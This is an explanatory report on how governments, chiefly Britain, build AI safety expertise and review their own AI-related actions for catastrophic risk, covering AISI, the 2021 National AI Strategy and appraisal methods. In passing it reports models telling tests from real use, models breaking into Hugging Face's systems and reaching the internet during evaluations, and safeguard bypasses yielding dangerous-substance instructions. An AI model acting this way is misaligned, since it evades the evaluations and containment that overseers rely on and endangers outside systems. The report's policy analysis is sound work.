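# How national governments build AI safety expertise and review their own actions for catastrophic risk

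## What government expertise in AI safety consists of

Government expertise in AI safety is a state's ability to find out what advanced AI systems can do, judge how they might cause serious harm, and act on what it finds. Britain opened the first state body dedicated to AI safety, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted similar bodies in ten other countries. Governments began at a disadvantage because private companies build the technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that states also built their nuclear institutions only after nuclear technology had changed strategic competition. In that case, however, governments had developed the technology themselves.

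Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on a national or global scale, such as mass deaths, the collapse of essential services or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An unlikely event can therefore deserve a lot of government attention if it would be severe enough.

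### Frontier AI, evaluation and the routes to catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a long task on a computer. The models that count as frontier AI change quickly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples. By late September 2026, their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had launched GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

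An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers set two groups the same task, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before release, so that the developer can fix flaws before users encounter them. It cannot catch every risk, because some appear only once companies and public agencies are using a system, as Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser at AISI, points out in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

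Two of the three routes to catastrophe that governments mostly consider are attacks on infrastructure and biological or chemical weapons. In the first, somebody uses AI to break into the computers that run power, water or hospitals. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to prepare for such an attack within two years. In the second, a model helps an untrained person make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but this does not show that the models gave such help.

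Even without a malicious user, AI systems could come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The British government told Parliament in March 2026 that many experts take this possibility seriously, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* records. In November AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that it believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain.

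Officials working on AI safety normally face that mixture of alarm and uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Expertise can shorten the wait for evidence and help officials tell weak findings from strong ones, though it does not remove the dilemma.

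### The six parts of government capacity

Government capacity consists of people, access to models, computing power, secure facilities, legal powers and routes to decision-makers. Some are easier to count than others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index with criteria for scoring countries, has six tests of research and risk-assessment capacity: a national research institution or programme, dedicated funding, a published risk-assessment method, a public risk report, domestic research papers, and participation in international work. A country could pass all six tests even if its staff had never worked with an unreleased model.

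A government needs people who can design a test, run it and recognise when the result is unreliable. That last skill has become a larger part of the job because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues found. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that they do so with accuracy as high as 80%. A ministry without such staff cannot tell from a developer's safety report whether a test was sound or the model recognised it. Governments also need enough of these staff. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues found that the US federal government had capable teams, but that they were often small and overextended.

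A team with skilled staff but no access to models depends on what companies publish. Access comes in degrees. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the tester sends questions and sees only the answers, from white-box access, where the tester can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training), architecture and training data. Grey-box access lies in between. Access can also be lost quickly. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico. AISI still had its staff and tools but could not examine the new models until access returned after 17 days.

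Computing power limits how much a team can test. Models behave differently from one run to the next, so a tester who can run a test only ten times will probably miss a behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs. Even an open-weight model, which anybody may download, needs machines to run on, and a government may not be able to count on the machines in its own country. Researchers at the University of Oxford, in *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, told Parliament that Britain hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on in a crisis.

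Secure facilities matter because some tests require dangerous information. To check whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to write down what a correct answer looks like. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, has therefore assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, according to Asia Society. Good security also strengthens a government's case for examining a model's internals. Developers fear that a tester's systems will leak a model or its secrets. Hurel and colleagues write that developers restrict access as a result, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

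A government without legal powers can know about a danger but can only ask the company to deal with it. AISI cannot compel a developer to share a model. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) records a parliamentarian asking in January what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI judged that a model seriously risked helping users to develop such weapons. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use and pointed to laws for particular sectors. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a member of the House of Lords raised an actual case in June, saying that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, including a way to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic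 had released the model anyway. The minister answered that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised companies on their defences. She did not take up the call for a power to delay a launch. It is unclear from the exchange how serious the remaining flaws were, and a power to block releases would be of little use without people able to judge that.

The last part, a route to decision-makers, is easy to overlook because it costs almost nothing. AISI's November letter reached the Prime Minister, who quoted it to a parliamentary committee and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Members of Parliament had found it harder to reach AISI. In September, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost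 two months.

Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack specialists. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Its main American example is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can make recommendations but does not control model releases.

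### Understanding the technology and understanding the state's own part

All six parts serve two different tasks. One is to understand the technology: what a model can do and how it might fail. The other is to know what the state's own actions do to the risk. Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy put the second task in so many words when it asked "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". A public-sector action is anything a public body does that affects AI, and the main kinds are these:

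- Funding: Britain's sovereign AI fund invests £500 million directly in British AI companies.
- Building computing facilities: a state pays for a national supercomputer and lets researchers and start-ups train models on it.
- Buying: Britain's AI hardware plan includes up to £400 million to purchase new types of chip.
- Using: a welfare office lets a model sort claims before an official sees them.
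- Testing: AISI examined Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before Anthropic released them.
- Regulating: Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.
- Restricting trade: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the same two models.

The American order shows why skill at evaluating models does not bring skill at judging the effects of government action. The department acted over a perceived flaw in the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until 1 July, according to a University of Surrey press release. A good evaluation could establish whether the flaw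 was real, but no test of a model could show what would have happened without the order. To say whether the order made anyone safer, officials would also need to know who would have exploited the flaw in those weeks, who would have used the models for defence, and what each group turned to instead.

The same action can also reduce risk or increase it. Forethought argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a government that uses AI well will respond better to AI-driven dangers, but that one that adopts it hastily may deploy unsafe systems or accelerate an arms race. Even testing carries risk. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and that in August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet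 and exploited an outside service during a test. Companies ran these tests, but a government that evaluates hacking ability has to run similar ones.

Governments have put much more effort into the first task. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in May 2026 that the state risked deploying AI across public services faster than it could evaluate or govern the technology, and lacked ways to measure whether its oversight worked (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). The warning was about everyday public services, not catastrophe, but a government that cannot tell whether its oversight of a welfare system works is unlikely to do better with a rarer and larger danger.

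### In-house experts or outsiders

A government could leave this work to AI companies, which know their own models best, to university researchers, or to the small industry of independent evaluators. These evaluators include METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can carry out, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue aims of their own.

The usual reason for governments not to rely entirely on developers and outside researchers is that they may not be independent. Developers have the knowledge, but Hurel and colleagues note that working fast and under commercial pressure may leave developers with blind spots. Outside researchers have ties too, and Hurel and colleagues disclose that Google supported their project. Another reason is secrecy, since a university laboratory cannot easily test a model against classified intelligence it is not allowed to read.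 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists such intelligence among the things the US government has and no company can replicate, along with secure computing and expertise in defence against weapons of mass destruction.

CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI's in-house experts found over a dozen flaws that could have let someone use the model to make a biological weapon, and that all of them were fixed by the release. It is unclear whether a private evaluator would have found the same flaws. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for technical experts in government partly so that agencies know which AI systems to buy. Officials also need expertise to judge the work of consultants, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

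Testing requires independent scrutiny of AI systems that cost billions of dollars to train. One argument for using outsiders is that the public sector pays less than the companies that compete for the same staff. Wallich also points to rigid promotion structures, and to security clearance rules that can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions. Name-blind recruitment, though well meant, can make a rare specialist harder to spot. AISI has still recruited well, helped by special permission to hire faster, but Wallich thinks repeating that across government would take more effort.

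Skills also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year to February 2026, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that would take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that would take about half an hour. By the end of that year, tests designed for the old level would have been of little use, and a specialist who had spent the year in meetings instead of working with new models would have fallen behind too. People who work with new models every day, most of them outside government, can keep up more easily.

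O'Brien and colleagues accept that most of the relevant expertise lies outside government and look for ways to borrow it. They propose a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearance, and contracts that an agency signs in advance and activates in a crisis, because ordinary federal hiring takes months and a crisis may require experts within days. This seems the most realistic approach to the first task, particularly for a country that cannot afford a large institute. The government still needs permanent officials who can choose the right experts and understand their reports, so O'Brien and colleagues also recommend investing in technical recruiters. The second task is harder to give to outsiders. An outside expert can test a model at short notice, but whoever judges how a planned purchase, subsidy or export rule will affect the risk has to see the plan while ministers can still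 change it.

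## 2021 to early 2023: Britain's National AI Strategy sets the task

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". The AI Council, an independent committee of experts from industry, universities and the public sector, had called for such a strategy eight months earlier. Most of the document concerns growth through training more AI specialists, attracting investment and persuading more businesses to use the technology. The work on catastrophic risk comes in a section at the end, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), and consists of proposals.

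That short section marked a change. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had judged many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". Ministers now wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's and aims that differ from those its makers intended. According to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the government had never affirmed this before. Ministers added that the government's first focus remained the economic and social effects of systems already in use.

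### The four commitments

The strategy lists the government's commitments in two places. A summary table near the front sorts them by deadline, into the next three months, the next six, and the next "12 months and beyond". Pillar 3, the part on governing AI, ends with its own list of ten actions. Of the four commitments that bear on whether the state could understand catastrophic risk, only two appear in both the table and the list.

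| Commitment | Where it appears | Deadline | Lead body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning for AI safety | Summary table only | Six months, so March 2022 | None named |
| Coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term AI safety and risks | Pillar 3 only | None | Office for AI |
| Work with national security, defence and leading researchers on catastrophic risk | Both, in different words | 12 months and beyond | None named |
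| Update guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | Both | 12 months and beyond | None named; the Alan Turing Institute is the partner |

Horizon scanning means monitoring, in an organised way, developments that may matter to policy later. For AI safety, it might mean tracking how quickly models improve at finding software flaws, so officials have some warning before criminals can use that ability.

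The cross-government assessment was to include "evaluating technical expertise in government" and the value of research infrastructure. Done thoroughly, this would have produced a first stocktake of the state's people and computing power. The horizon scanning had a deadline, but the evaluation of expertise did not. This order is odd, because a government needs to know whether it has anyone able to interpret the signals before it sets up a team to look for them.

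The guidance was the most modest of the four. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had written the first version with two government teams in 2019. It describes harms that AI systems can cause in public services and ways to counter them. The update would add interactive workbooks. Such guidance can help a welfare office that wants to install a model, but it is of little help to a minister deciding whether to pay for a supercomputer.

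### One commitment in two wordings

In the strategy's summary table, the government set out to work with security agencies, defence staff and leading researchers to understand "what public sector actions can safely advance AI and ...". In the Pillar 3 list, it promised to work with the same people to understand "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The difference is unexplained and may be only an editing accident, but an official following the first wording would have done quite different work from one following the second.

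For example, by March 2023 the government had announced £900 million for a shared AI Research Resource and an exascale supercomputer, a machine that performs a billion billion calculations a second and would be able to run large AI models. Under the table's wording, officials would have had to examine whether the machines would mainly serve safety researchers who could not otherwise afford the computing, or would help more groups to build powerful models. Under the Pillar 3 wording, they could have left the plan alone and studied how a catastrophe might begin and what could stop it, treating the state as a protector without considering whether it might be a cause.

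The Pillar 3 wording can be defended. Foreign companies and hostile states can cause a catastrophe that no British spending decision would have prevented, so a country that looks only at its own actions will miss most of the danger. Officials also have to know how catastrophes arise before they can say which actions make them more likely. But the state's own actions are the part of the problem that ministers can change without anyone else's agreement, and a government that studies only outside threats may keep adding to the risk itself.

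The table's wording also has weaknesses. It directs officials to find actions that help, so they could have listed worthy projects, such as grants for safety research, without asking which existing programmes increased catastrophic risk. It also combines two aims, advancing AI and reducing that risk, with no guidance for when they conflict. Both versions list the same partners. Defence and intelligence staff know about threats, and researchers know about the technology, but neither group runs the subsidies, purchases and computing programmes that a review of public-sector actions would have to cover. Neither version lists the Treasury or the departments that promote AI.

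### Strategies elsewhere

In the United States, Congress had asked for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In their final report of 2021, the commissioners warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They recommended caution about new regulation and discussed export controls to keep technology with military uses away from China. They therefore examined public-sector actions, but judged them chiefly by whether the United States would stay ahead. Ritchie and colleagues mention no recommendation that the government check whether its own actions made a catastrophe more likely, though they give only a short account of a very long report. The commission could only advise, so any order would have had to come from Congress or the president.

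China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Ritchie and colleagues attribute some of the impetus for the plan to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. The plan also called for monitoring and early warning of security risks from AI, similar to Britain's promise to anticipate and prevent catastrophe. The plan is not known to have ordered a review of whether China's own drive to lead added to the danger. The European Union's 2018 Coordinated Plan focused on a predictable legal framework and the protection of fundamental rights.

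The question in Britain's summary table was therefore probably unusual for its time. The next problem was whether anybody had to answer it.

### Six questions to put to a mandate

A mandate is an instruction in a strategy, order or law that gives a public body a task. It is more likely to produce something if it specifies who is responsible, the deadline, the method, the funding, what will be published and who must act on the result. The catastrophic-risk commitment does badly on all six points.

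Both wordings list partners for the task but no leader. The government made the Office for AI responsible for delivering the strategy as a whole, so the task fell to the Office by default. The Office was a policy team that answered to the business and digital ministries and served as the AI Council's secretariat. It needed help from the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies but had no evident authority over them.

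The deadline was also vague, since the task was for the next "12 months and beyond", with no end date. The government did not specify a method either. Officials could have satisfied the text with a single workshop or with a two-year study of every AI programme in Whitehall.

Outside experts noticed the lack of money at once. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on extreme risks at Oxford and Cambridge, commended the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate such dangers. But they said it must fund its promises on horizon scanning, progress monitoring and safety research in the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Tom Rodden, the digital ministry's chief scientific adviser, promised in slides that an Action Plan would follow the Spending Review and include the level of investment in AI.

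The government promised to publish, at regular intervals, quantitative indicators of AI's effects on the economy and society "to hold ourselves to account". Such indicators can all improve while nobody examines catastrophic risk. The government could also have announced that it had finished a review with the intelligence agencies, and said who carried it out, even though some of the findings would have had to stay secret.

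Both versions of the task only require officials to "understand" something, so nobody had to act on the result. The government expected the AI Council to hold it to account for the strategy's actions, which made the council the closest thing to an enforcer. The UK Government's *AI Council* page describes a non-statutory committee, so no law gave it powers or protected its existence. Its members met quarterly and could ask what had happened to a commitment, but the government did not have to answer.

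This was one line in a long strategy, and ministers could reasonably have wanted to explore an unfamiliar subject before fixing a plan. But they were more specific elsewhere in the same document, where the government promised that a white paper on regulating AI, a formal statement of policy, would appear in early 2022. Because the strategy gave a date, everyone could see that the white paper was about a year late.

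### What the government delivered

The commitments with a clear owner and product did best. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government expert body, had three months to publish a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It published one before the end of 2021. The Cabinet Office's digital team produced a standard for telling the public how government uses algorithms, but a member of the CDEI's advisory board later told The Record that central government had not adopted it extensively.

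The deadline for horizon scanning passed in March 2022. At a meeting on 28 April, members of the AI Council (2022) suggested that the coming Action Plan explain the reasoning behind its indicators, and asked whether it could report in more detail on progress with the strategy's actions. An account of each action would have exposed any gaps. Four weeks later Lord Parkinson, a digital minister, described the strategy's progress to the House of Lords. His speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), covered skills, data, procurement and autonomous weapons, but did not mention horizon scanning for safety, long-term risk or catastrophe. The omission proves little by itself, because he was answering a debate on other reports and referred peers to the Action Plan for a full update.

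That plan, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), followed on 18 July. It lists dozens of achievements, many with funding figures, such as £117 million for centres that train doctoral students, £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, and over £7 million for a database to fight child abuse. It mentions none of the four commitments, which were to set up horizon scanning for AI safety, evaluate the government's own expertise, work with defence and national security on catastrophic risk, and update the Turing guidance.

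The progress report may have left out work that was still under way, since work with intelligence agencies can be secret and the guidance could have been partly written. But Parliament and the public had no way to tell whether unmentioned work was continuing or had been abandoned. The indicators were not ready either. The government said that it was "developing appropriate metrics" and collecting baseline data on the size of the AI sector, and it promised to return to the indicators in yearly updates.

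Political turmoil explains some of the drift. Boris Johnson, whose government wrote the strategy, resigned in the summer of 2022. Liz Truss succeeded him but lasted 49 days, and Rishi Sunak took over in the autumn. When the AI Council (2022) met on 27 September, a year after the strategy's publication, officials told members about the new ministers' priorities and commitment to growth. They still planned annual updates. The minutes record discussions of regulation, skills and research funding, but none of the safety commitments.

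The members did hear about an Alan Turing Institute report on regulators' capacity to deal with AI, which was the closest thing to the promised evaluation of expertise. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Institute found that regulators knew too little about AI, coordinated poorly and were short of resources. But the report covered the bodies that regulate sectors such as finance and communications, not the departments that fund, build and buy AI.

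The government also addressed AI through emergency planning. It had said in the AI strategy that a forthcoming National Resilience Strategy would review its approach to emerging technologies, and it published this in December 2022 as the Resilience Framework. In January 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible, told the Lords that AI was a chronic risk, like climate change, and needed a different response from an acute risk such as a flood. The debate, in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), also shows that the existing system was poorly suited to the task. When a peer asked whether the government's classified risk assessment would cover more than the next five years, the minister conceded that those years were the main focus.

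The resilience system's "lead government department" model makes a department responsible for each risk and for ensuring investment against it. This works better for floods than for a technology that one department promotes, another buys and a third sees as a threat. Peers also pressed for an independent body to monitor progress, but the minister said that the government preferred to rely on Parliament's existing committees and a new annual statement.

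The UK Government finally published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March 2023. In it, ministers announced a central risk function that would keep a register of AI risks for the whole economy, including high-impact, low-probability risks such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence. They also announced horizon scanning. Both were still plans, a year after the deadline for horizon scanning had passed. In 2021 horizon scanning was supposed to make government more aware of AI safety, but now it was mainly meant to spot trends and opportunities so that the regulatory framework could keep up. It would also help identify new risks.

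The white paper planned for the government to review its own actions only in regulation. A central team would collect evidence on whether the new regulatory framework reduced unacceptable risks and whether regulators were holding back innovation, and ministers could then change the rules. The paper contained no comparable plan to find out how the £900 million for computing, which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, celebrated in its foreword, would affect catastrophic risk. Ministers were also still asking what additional expertise government might need, this time to put the regulatory principles into practice. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, had urged Parliament to make sure that regulation could draw on such expertise.

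No published result can be found for either wording of the commitment on catastrophic risk, and no published evaluation of technical expertise across government can be found from these years. Some later work resembles the long-term assessment. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) recorded that the central risk function was at work in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) by January 2024. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to DSIT's AI risk register and to a separate analysis of chronic risks, according to Hansard. Both deal with risks facing the country, which is the question in Pillar 3, and work on that question seems to have lasted longer than work on the one in the summary table.

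### The end of the AI Council and the Office for AI

Ministers said in the white paper that they would review the AI Council's role. The Council last met on 21 June 2023, and the UK Government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice of 7 July, confirmed that it was ending. The official reason was that members' terms of up to three years had run out. DSIT would consult a wider group of advisers, and a newly formed Foundation Model Taskforce would drive the work on AI safety. Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) records a minister telling Parliament in October that the aim was more diverse advice. Individual advisers can be just as expert as a council, but the government did not say who would take over the Council's job of holding it to account for the strategy.

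An MP on the Business and Trade Committee asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the Council, whether the strategy was still relevant. "I could not tell you whether there is a functioning AI strategy," Hall replied, and added, "There is a strategy on the Web." With the Council gone, she had no official role and learned about government policy mostly from the press.

The Office for AI lasted somewhat longer, but the government moved it into DSIT and then dissolved it into the department's AI Policy Directorate. According to the office's old web page, a separate brand was no longer necessary because AI had become central to the whole department's work. The change may well have meant that more officials worked on AI. But the team responsible for delivering the 2021 commitments no longer existed under that name, and anyone checking on those commitments had to ask a department with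 many other responsibilities.

The ten-year strategy would have run until 2031. In January 2025 a later British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The OECD's entry on it, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), describes the plan as Britain's central AI strategy document.

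## How a public body can review its own actions

The 2021 strategy told officials to find out which public-sector actions would advance AI safely and reduce catastrophic risk, but it did not tell them how. Governments already have tools for similar problems, including risk registers, cost-benefit appraisal and reviews of dangerous research. A public body could build a review of its AI work from parts of them, in six steps:

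1. List the actions that may affect AI.
2. Trace how each action affects capability (what AI systems can do, and who can use them) and protection (society's means of preventing or surviving harm).
3. Estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action.
4. Score the likelihood and impact of the possible harms, with ranges.
5. Choose whether to proceed, add conditions, redesign the action or stop it.
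6. Repeat the review on a schedule.

### Listing the actions

A department that lists only its "AI programmes" will miss many other actions that affect AI. Tax relief for data centres, a visa route for engineers and a new supercomputer for weather forecasters can all do so, though none may have "AI" in its title. Starting from budgets, contracts and legal powers is safer. The list should include plans, which ministers can change more easily than signed contracts, and decisions to end something, such as a grant scheme for safety research.

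In Britain, many of these decisions already go through a common process. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public proposals, separates appraisal, which comes before approval, from evaluation, which comes after. If officials had to consider catastrophic risk during appraisal, they could review most spending plans while there was still time to change them. This would still miss emergency decisions such as the American order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models.

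Officials may also leave an action off the list because they do not see its relevance or do not want to include it. American rules for research on dangerous pathogens offer a partial remedy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires lead researchers who apply for federal money to state in writing whether their project could make a pathogen more dangerous, even if the answer is no. A national review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An AI version would require the head of each programme to sign a similar statement. Most of the answers would be no, and the paperwork would annoy people, but there would be a record of who gave each answer.

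### Tracing effects on capability and protection

The main theory for this step is differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it to explore how the risks might change depending on whether advanced AI arrives before or after other technologies.

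The theory starts from pessimism about bans. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg looked at past attempts to restrict technologies and found none that worked completely. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, or one authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when small groups could develop the technology cheaply and had strong reasons to want it. A government that cannot prevent a technology may still be able to influence which technologies arrive first. Sandberg's example is vaccines, which could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas if people had invented them before long sea voyages began.

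Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the technology itself, as seat belts do in cars. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does in place of coal. In AI, a training method that makes a model less likely to pursue aims of its own would be a safety technology, while software that repairs flaws in hospital networks would be a defensive one. A model that can only predict protein shapes might substitute for a general model that can also explain how to misuse proteins.

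Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop the idea under a new name. Their version includes delaying or halting risky technologies as well as advancing protective ones, and they suggest government research funding as one place to apply it. The policy works only if officials can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink et al. conclude only that both are "sometimes viable".

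Many technologies can both reduce and increase risk, which is probably the most serious objection to applying differential development to AI. Software that finds security flaws helps attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first. Even safety research can add to capability, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful, and companies will use it in more places. Sandberg accepts that differential development is less likely to succeed with general-purpose technologies. The best reply is to assess the particular action rather than the technology as a whole. If a ministry pays for a flaw-finding tool and gives it to hospitals and software makers some weeks before anyone else, it probably improves protection. If it publishes the tool on the first day, it could improve or weaken protection. The reviewer should therefore record who gets the result, when they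 get it and what else they would need to do harm with it.

Effects are also hard to predict. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that people can predict effects well enough when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for others to watch what happens. Nuclear weapons met the first condition, since people knew before building one that it would be more destructive than a conventional weapon. AI only partly meets these conditions. Researchers can often extrapolate from one model to the next, but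 a new model may reach users all over the world on the day of its release.

Some researchers doubt that a government should slow scientific progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model in which large organisations, the defenders, work at the frontier of knowledge, while the small groups that might cause harm use technology that is *T* years old. If knowledge grows at a rate *g* each year, the frontier is ahead by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*T*. For example, with a ten-year lag the factor is 1.22 at 2% growth and 1.48 at 4%, so faster science widens the defenders' lead. The effect is weaker if AI gives small groups some of the newest capabilities immediately. If AI closes half of the gap in knowledge, the two factors drop to about 1.10 and 1.19. The argument applies only when the danger comes from those who are behind, so it does not cover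 a leading developer that loses control of its own system.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a government that regulates lightly and relies on defensive technology would need defences that work in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction. The paper is pessimistic about achieving that, though it accepts that the approach may avoid some risks. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) explains why timing matters even if the final set of technologies stays the same. Scaling up a technology slowly gives people time to learn whether it is dangerous and to build protection before it operates at a large scale, when its harms may be harder to mitigate. A supercomputer that brings general AI research forward by a year therefore also gives safety researchers a year less to work, and a reviewer should count that lost time against the project.

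Reviewers may also favour their own programmes. A ministry that has announced a new computing centre can easily describe it as protective, and researchers may redescribe their work to match. Sandberg observes that academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily". The usual remedy is to appoint reviewers with no stake in the programme, and the tools below show how far governments have done this. Sandberg adds that a protective project needs only one willing funder. A government can therefore pay for a useful defence even if other governments wrongly think it worthless, but stopping a dangerous project requires everyone able to carry it out to hold back.

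### Estimating the counterfactual

An action can have large effects and still make no difference to the outcome, because somebody else would have done the same thing. The conclusion of a review can therefore depend heavily on what would have happened without the action.

Suppose a public computing facility gives 80 units of computing to general AI research and 20 to safety research. Economists call work "additional" if it would not have happened anyway. Suppose each additional unit of general research adds one unit of risk, and each additional unit of safety research removes one.

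Many general researchers could have bought computing elsewhere, so perhaps only 10% of their work is additional. Safety researchers have fewer alternatives, so perhaps 60% of their work is additional. The facility then adds 8 units of risk (10% of 80) and removes 12 (60% of 20), so risk falls by 4. But if 20% of the general research is additional, the facility adds 16 units and still removes 12, so risk rises by 4. The break-even point is 15%, where the facility adds and removes 12 units.

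The facility has the same building, budget and users in both cases, so whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends only on what would have happened without it. A critic could cite the 80:20 split and a minister could cite the safety projects, but neither would show which effect the facility has.

The only reason to assume equal weights is convenience. If a unit of additional safety research removes *r* times as much risk as a unit of additional general research adds, the break-even point becomes 15% multiplied by *r*. The table shows the results for several versions of the example, in all of which 60% of the safety research is additional.

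| Version of the example | General research that is additional | Risk added | Risk removed | Net change | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 8 | 12 | −4 | 15% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 16 | 12 | +4 | 15% |
| Safety research half as powerful | 10% | 8 | 6 | +2 | 7.5% |
| Safety research twice as powerful | 20% | 16 | 24 | −8 | 30% |
| Equal weights, with 70 units for general research and 30 for safety | 20% | 14 | 18 | −4 | about 26% |

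Even good safety research might reduce risk by only half as much, because some of it could also make models more capable. If a quarter of the additional safety work added risk in this way, the facility's safety programme would remove 9 units of risk and add 3, for a net reduction of 6. This is how the calculation accounts for the objection about dual-use technologies. General research might also reduce risk on balance, for instance if most of it went into better defences against disease. There would then be no break-even point, and the more work the facility made possible, the safer it would be.

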